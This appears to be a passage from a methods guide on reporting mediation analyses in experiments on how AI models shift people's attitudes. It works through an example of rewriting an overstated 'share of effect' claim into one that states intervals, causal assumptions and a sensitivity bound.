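| Materials | Prompts, model versions and settings | Code, and transcripts where privacy allows |

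Lee and colleagues recommend that authors without a registered plan call their analysis exploratory. They also recommend that authors always report the treatment's effect on the mediator and the mediator's association with the outcome, and add direct and indirect effects only if they find the causal assumptions plausible.

### Rewriting an overstated result

Suppose a study with 1,000 people per arm concludes that "63% of the effect was due to trust". The new model moved attitudes 8 points further than the old one and raised trust by 2 points on a 10-point scale. Each point of trust was associated with a 2.5-point difference in attitude, so the estimated indirect effect was 5 points, or 63% of the 8-point total.

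The sentence leaves out the comparison, the uncertainty and the assumptions. It also puts the emphasis on a share, although Lee and colleagues advise focusing on the effects themselves because shares can be very uncertain. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 20 within arms and trust has one of 2, a defensible version would be:

> The new model moved attitudes 8 points further than the old one (95% interval 6.2 to 9.8) and raised trust 2 points more (1.8 to 2.2). We did not randomize trust. If trust changed before attitudes did, and no unmeasured factor influenced both, about 5 of the 8 points passed through trust (4.0 to 6.0). A correlation of 0.25 between the residuals of the trust and attitude models would reduce this estimate to zero.

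Even this version is too strong if participants rated their trust only after giving their final attitude, because agreeing with the AI may have made them trust it. In that case, the study could report that the new model raised both trust and agreement, and that people who trusted it more also agreed with it more, but it should leave out the 5 points.
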